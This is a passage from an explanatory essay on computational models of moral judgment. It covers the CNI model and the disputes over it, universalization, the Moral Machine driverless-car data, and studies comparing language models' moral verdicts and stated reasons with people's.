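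Gawronski and four co-authors introduced the CNI model in 2017 to remove this ambiguity. The letters stand for consequences, norms and inaction. Using the model requires both dilemmas in which a norm tells people to act and dilemmas in which a norm forbids it. One scenario, which has four versions, puts the participant in charge of a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the only drug that would stop the virus from spreading would kill the student. In the other two, she will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which might spread the virus. In one version of each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in the other it only causes stomach cramps.

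The model represents each answer as the end of a path through a tree, which Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) describe in *Norm conflicts and morality*:

1. With probability C, the person chooses the option with the better consequences.
2. If not, then with probability N the person follows the norm.
3. If neither happens, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

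When the virus is deadly, the consequences favour giving the student the drug and the norm forbids it. A person can therefore decide to give it either because of the consequences or because neither consequences nor norms settled the matter:

P(give the drug) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

The table shows what the model implies for all four versions if C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.5.

| Act | Effect of the virus on others | Norm | Better consequences | Chance of acting |
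|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | Death | Forbids acting | Acting | 51% |
| Give the drug | Cramps | Forbids acting | Not acting | 21% |
| Send the student home | Cramps | Requires acting | Acting | 79% |
| Send the student home | Death | Requires acting | Not acting | 49% |

This model has to fit four percentages with only three parameters, so data can contradict it. It implies that better consequences raise the chance of acting by the same amount whether a norm forbids the act or requires it. In the table, the increase is 30 percentage points in both cases. Gawronski and Ng report that the model has fitted the data adequately in all but a few studies, with participants from four continents. When people took the test twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only at 0.41 for I.

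The model has changed how psychologists interpret some older findings. People with stronger psychopathic traits tend to respond less to both norms and consequences, so their willingness to push the man doesn't make them committed utilitarians. Women are more sensitive to norms than men and have a stronger general preference for inaction, but the two groups don't differ significantly in sensitivity to consequences. In four experiments, participants responded less to consequences when a dilemma described what "might" happen instead of what "will" happen, but their sensitivity to norms didn't reliably change.

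The model also adds detail to the finding that reflection can favour deontological answers. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants (described in Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*). In each experiment, people who had to think of reasons for their answers scored higher on N than people who had to rely on intuition. Thinking about their intuitions did not raise N, and C rose in only one of the experiments.

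### Disputes over the CNI model

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that a preference for inaction is often part of deontology. The rule "first, do no harm" forbids causing harm even to prevent more of it, so anyone who follows it will often refuse to act. The CNI model would count much of this refusal as a general preference for inaction (I), although it comes from a moral rule.

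Baron and Goodwin also doubt that researchers can reverse a norm without changing its strength. In one CNI dilemma, a surgeon could kill a patient and give his organs to others. In the reversed version, the surgeon could stop a colleague from doing so. Most people think the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to stop someone else from killing. Stopping a colleague also has other consequences, such as undermining the hospital's lines of authority.

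Baron and Goodwin's most damaging evidence comes from dilemmas in which norms and consequences favour the same option. In one of the original CNI studies, about 30% of answers to these dilemmas went against both. In the CNI model, such answers reflect a general preference for action or inaction. Baron and Goodwin suspected that participants disagreed with the CNI researchers about what the norms or consequences were. They gave 100 people two of the original dilemmas and three new ones, and also asked which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. On the original dilemmas, 26% to 40% of answers went against both norms and consequences as the CNI researchers had classified them, compared with 4% to 9% by the participants' own classification.

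Some of the comments explain why. One participant would have flown in specialists to treat the student, and another would have put her in quarantine. In a dilemma about paying a ransom to save a journalist from beheading, the researchers assumed that a norm favoured paying, but one participant thought nobody should ever pay ransoms.

However, the low figures may overstate the misunderstanding, because people gave their classifications after choosing. Baron and Goodwin suggest that some participants adjusted their view of the norm or the outcome to match their choice, much as Holyoak and Powell's theory would predict. Even so, when a model relies on the researchers' classification, a disagreement about the facts can look like a difference in moral sensitivity. In a later response, Baron and Goodwin add that psychopathy, for example, might affect how people interpret an ambiguous dilemma rather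 than how much they care about norms.

Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) replied in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, and Gawronski and Ng extend the defence. They say the model describes patterns in people's answers, not what people are thinking, since someone can conform to a rule without consciously following it. In a check of each dilemma, answers varied with norms and consequences as intended, except in the ransom dilemma, which they now advise researchers to leave out. They also argue that the model allows for stricter duties against causing harm, because the model's inaction parameter, I, captures the difference.

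Accepting that last reply means accepting part of Baron and Goodwin's point. If someone thinks killing is worse than letting die, some of that conviction will appear in I. So researchers can't measure how deontological people's judgments are by looking only at N.

The order of the steps in the tree is also arbitrary. If people consider norms before consequences, the percentages in the table still fit perfectly, but C becomes 0.42 and N becomes 0.28. A person who seemed more sensitive to norms now seems more sensitive to consequences. *CAN Algorithm* proposes another tree, in which the two considerations compete and the stronger one wins, and this tree can also reproduce all four percentages exactly. Gawronski and Ng report that reversing C and N did not change the findings of the original CNI paper. Comparisons between groups therefore seem safer than the claim that someone cares more about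 norms than about consequences.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer question whether one value of C or N can cover all four versions. Preventing deaths is a much stronger reason than preventing cramps, so the chance that consequences decide the answer should differ too. They let participants skip dilemmas they couldn't decide, which gave them enough data to estimate the parameters separately. The best-fitting version had eight parameters. With three possible responses to each of four kinds of dilemma, there are only eight independent percentages to fit, so such a model could fit almost any averages. Gawronski and Ng think the option to skip may itself have distorted the answers, since 74% of the skips were on dilemmas where norms and consequences conflict. They agree that the worry about separate parameters is justified and are working on another method.

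All these models use dilemmas that researchers have already sorted by norm and outcome, which is why Quinlan and Cohen object that the models assume what they should test. N measures how closely answers follow a norm that the researchers chose, so it doesn't solve the problem of selecting which norms apply to a new case.

### Inferring what the agent intends

A model that generates verdicts has to start with what the agent can do and what would happen as a result. *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) represents a case as an influence diagram, which links an agent's options to their effects and to how much the agent values those effects. The model infers the agent's intentions by comparing what the agent did with what the agent would have done if things had been different.

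In a simplified version, we can ask whether the bystander would still act if a particular effect were going to happen anyway:

- If the five were going to be safe anyway, she would have no reason to turn the trolley. So she intends to save them.
- If the workman on the side track were going to die anyway, she would still turn the trolley. So she doesn't intend his death.
- If the man on the footbridge were about to fall in front of the trolley anyway, she would have no reason to push him. So she intends the collision.

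These classifications match those that Mikhail's rules produce, but they don't rely on a presumption that people mean well. If a bystander turns a trolley away from one person and onto five, an observer can infer that she cares unusually strongly about the one, or that she wants the five dead.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the model to explain numerical ratings of intention and permissibility in both familiar and new trolley problems. Numerical predictions are an advantage over rules that only permit or forbid. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, there was a 16-point gap between approval of Ned's act and of Oscar's. A model that treats harmful intention as one consideration among others can allow for that gap, unlike a rule that forbids Ned's act outright.

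But the size of the gap depends on how much a harmful intention weighs against the lives saved, and a theory of intention doesn't supply that weight. Researchers can make a real prediction by estimating the weight from some trolley cases and applying it to others. Someone must still decide which effects to include in the diagram, and a diagram of a trolley accident doesn't represent promises or debts.

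### What if everyone did that?

Some acts are harmless when one person does them but disastrous when many do. Suppose a lake's fish can survive if three people use a new, more effective fishing hook, but will die out if seven do. One person starts using the hook, and nobody else will. He does no lasting damage and breaks no explicit rule, but many people would still ask, "What if everyone did that?"

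Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2021), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, turned this question into a computational model. It works in three steps:

1. Count how many people would want to do the same thing.
2. Work out what would happen if they all felt free to do it.
3. Judge the act less acceptable the worse that outcome would be.

In their fishing experiments, Levine and colleagues varied how many other people wanted to use the new hook while keeping the actual effects the same. If only one other person is interested, the lake would survive even if everyone felt free to use the hook, so universalization predicts that using it is acceptable, but if twenty are interested, it predicts that using it is wrong. A model that considers only the act's actual consequences would predict no difference, and so would a fixed rule for or against the hook. Adults' judgments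 followed the pattern that universalization predicts, and children's judgments were similar.

This is a strong result for such a simple model, because the number of interested people is taken from the story rather than from the judgments. Unlike Kant's test, the model also doesn't classify leaving home at six to avoid the traffic as wrong, since nothing terrible would happen if everyone did it.

Like Kant's test, though, it needs a rule for leaving irrelevant details out of the description of the act. It also explains little about the footbridge case, where people object to the push itself and not to what would happen if others copied it.

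*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) applies the same idea to exceptions. It describes universalization as contractualist, meaning based on what people could agree to. If everyone could feel free to do something, presumably they could agree to permit it. Someone who does what not everyone could feel free to do is claiming a special privilege.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* asked people when it is acceptable to cut in line. Hardly anyone learns a list of exceptions to the rule against cutting, yet people readily judge new ones. A customer who has already bought soup and only needs a spoon might be allowed to go to the front, because the line would hardly slow down if everyone who needed a spoon did the same. A customer who is merely hungry would not be allowed to, because everyone in the line is hungry and there would soon be no line if they all cut. The paper models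 these judgments with a structure in which features of the situation affect people's evaluations, which in turn affect whether they prefer to allow or forbid the act.

This is a promising answer to Dancy's worry that exceptions have no obvious end. If people work out the exceptions from what the rule is for and what others could accept, nobody has to list them in advance. But waiting lines have a fairly clear purpose, and everyone in them wants much the same thing. It is harder to calculate what everyone could agree to when a patient's privacy conflicts with a stranger's safety, because the patient and the stranger have different things to lose.

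### Millions of choices about driverless cars

Experiments with a few dozen stories are too small to show how many regularities a model has missed. The Moral Machine website collected about 40 million decisions from visitors about whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. The dilemmas combine 20 kinds of character, including children, doctors, criminals and dogs, with facts such as whether the pedestrians are crossing legally and whether the car has to swerve.

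In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths used part of this dataset to compare simple models with a neural network. A simple model gives each kind of character a value and adds further weights for rules, such as sparing people who cross legally. The side with the higher total is more likely to be spared, according to the formula

P(spare side 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V1 − V2))

where V1 and V2 are the totals for the two sides. If the totals are equal, the prediction is 50%, and if side 1 is ahead by one point, it is 73%. A reader can see exactly why the model favours one side. The neural network starts from the same facts but can combine them in almost any way, so its thousands of weights are much harder to interpret.

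With enough data, the network predicted choices better than the simple models did. This shows that the simple models had missed real patterns, because fitting noise does not improve predictions of new choices. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths then looked for the dilemmas where the predictions of the simple model and the network differed most. This is more informative than looking for the simple model's worst errors, because few people saw each dilemma and an error may be due to chance.

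Some of the missing patterns were exceptions of the kind that deontologists discuss. People held illegal crossing against adults but were more forgiving of children. The usual preference for saving people over animals was weaker when the people were criminals. The researchers also improved the simple model by adding principles that apply when two groups differ in, for example, age or sex. They confirmed several of the patterns in new experiments, which is good evidence that they hadn't merely fitted the old choices.

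Few philosophers would defend a principle that makes criminals' lives count for less than other people's, however well it predicts visitors' choices. Some features also interact, as Kagan's criticism of additive arguments would suggest. For example, the penalty for crossing illegally depends on age. The network helped the researchers find which interactions mattered without fitting a number for every possible combination.

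*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) uses data from the same website to predict individuals' judgments. A visitor usually judged only 13 dilemmas, which is too few to estimate a separate value for every kind of character. The model instead gives each person weights on a smaller number of abstract dimensions, which somebody has to choose. It assumes that a person's weights probably resemble those of the surrounding group, so a few answers can be enough to predict the rest.

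### Language models and Gert's rules

Language models can read a case described in ordinary words, so nobody has to code its features first. In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released an early example, Delphi, trained on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Users soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could turn a condemnation into approval. Delphi's successors are far more capable, and researchers now test them on cases where a relevant fact changes.

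Several of these tests use ten moral rules proposed by Bernard Gert. Seven forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, depriving of freedom, depriving of pleasure, deceiving and cheating. The other three require keeping promises, obeying the law and doing one's duty. The list overlaps with Ross's, but most of Gert's rules forbid harm, and none is a general duty to do as much good as possible.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks one of these rules. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. They then rewrote the dilemmas to stress the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with family members. They gave each version to each model 60 times in several formats to reduce the influence of wording.

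In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Nearly all the models became more willing to break it when the dilemmas were changed, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts in the same direction. But people shifted most when a family member was involved (12 points) and least when the text stressed the benefits (8 points), while the models on average did the reverse.

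A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change its answers when people changed theirs. GPT-4o-Mini matched people on 65% of the originals, and the older OpenHermes-2.5 on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts correlated more closely with people's when the changes to the dilemmas concerned benefits or suffering. Correlations across 20 dilemmas are imprecise, and both models are now old. Still, the study shows why a high score on one set of cases is weak evidence that a model has learned the exceptions.

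Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, tried to combine the flexibility of language models with features that people can inspect. They wrote 300 scenarios about breaking Gert's rules against killing, deceiving and breaking the law. There were 50 scenarios for each of six kinds of act, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. A survey of 101 people recorded whether they blamed the act, supported it or were neutral. The system then predicts a verdict as follows:

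1. A language model identifies the act, such as shooting a stranger.
2. An algorithm groups scenarios about the same kind of act if people's answers to them were similar.
3. A language model lists features that the scenarios in a group have in common, such as an armed attacker.
4. The system learns a weight for each feature and uses the weights to assign a scenario to a group. It then predicts the group's most common answer.

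The predictions matched most people's answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked language models directly for a verdict. That is a very low baseline, because random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time, and the language models were fairly small. The more useful result is that the system shows which features its predictions are based on, so critics can challenge them. In the published example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The system records an armed attacker, although the sentence mentions no weapon. If that feature affects the prediction, anyone can see that the system made a mistake in selecting it.

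### Agreement about verdicts but not reasons

Much larger models come closer to people's verdicts. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 items from ETHICS, a set of short moral problems that researchers often use to test language models. Three people judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with the majority on 88% to 89% of the items. Agreement was lower on questions of justice, between 82% and 88%.

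For some items, people and models also chose the principles behind their verdicts. The ten options came from Audi's version of Ross's duties and included harm, veracity, promise-keeping, justice and gratitude. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If one judge chooses harm and justice and another chooses harm and respect, the overlap is one third.

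People and models often reached the same verdict, but their answers about why an act was wrong had an average overlap of only 0.35. The overlap between two people was 0.42, so the gap between people and models is real but modest, and people often disagree with each other about the reasons for a shared verdict. The leading models had a higher overlap with one another, at 0.69.

Ross's theory can explain some of this disagreement. He holds that a lie can be wrong both as a harm and as a broken promise, so two people who each name one of these reasons may both be right. Their reasons still matter for prediction, because someone who objects only to the harm should accept a harmless lie, while someone who objects to the broken promise should not. Machidon and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasons may not have caused its answer. To find out whether judges rely on the principles they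 choose, researchers would have to remove one reason at a time and see whose verdict changes.

### Prediction without principles

If a language model could predict almost everyone's verdict on any new case, critics could no longer say that deontology's verdicts are unpredictable because moral judgments have no pattern. But the model's success wouldn't show that the pattern was simple or deontological, because a network with billions of weights can learn either a short list of duties or a hodgepodge of exceptions.

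Such a network also wouldn't supply the criteria for weighing principles that Rawls found missing in intuitionism. Suppose people disagree about whether the doctor should reveal a patient's secret, and the network correctly predicts that 80% would reveal it. The prediction shows how common each view is, but it doesn't offer the minority any reason to think the threat outweighs the promise. A deontologist who relied on it would still not have selected and weighed the principles.

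An accurate network is more useful as a standard of comparison. If ten rules and a few interactions between them predict new judgments nearly as well as the network does, critics have little left to call unsystematic. If the network does much better, the difference measures how much the rules leave out, and the network's predictions can help researchers find the missing features, as they did with the Moral Machine.

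The comparison has to include unfamiliar kinds of cases. If we set aside some of the driverless-car dilemmas and predict those, we only test a model on more choices of the same kind. A particularist expects rules to fail when the subject changes, and the simple Moral Machine models can't be tested for that because they have no way to represent a promise. A stronger test would be to fit a set of rules to judgments about physical harm and promises in separate stories, fix the weights, and then predict what people will say about the doctor whose patient threatens to kill someone.
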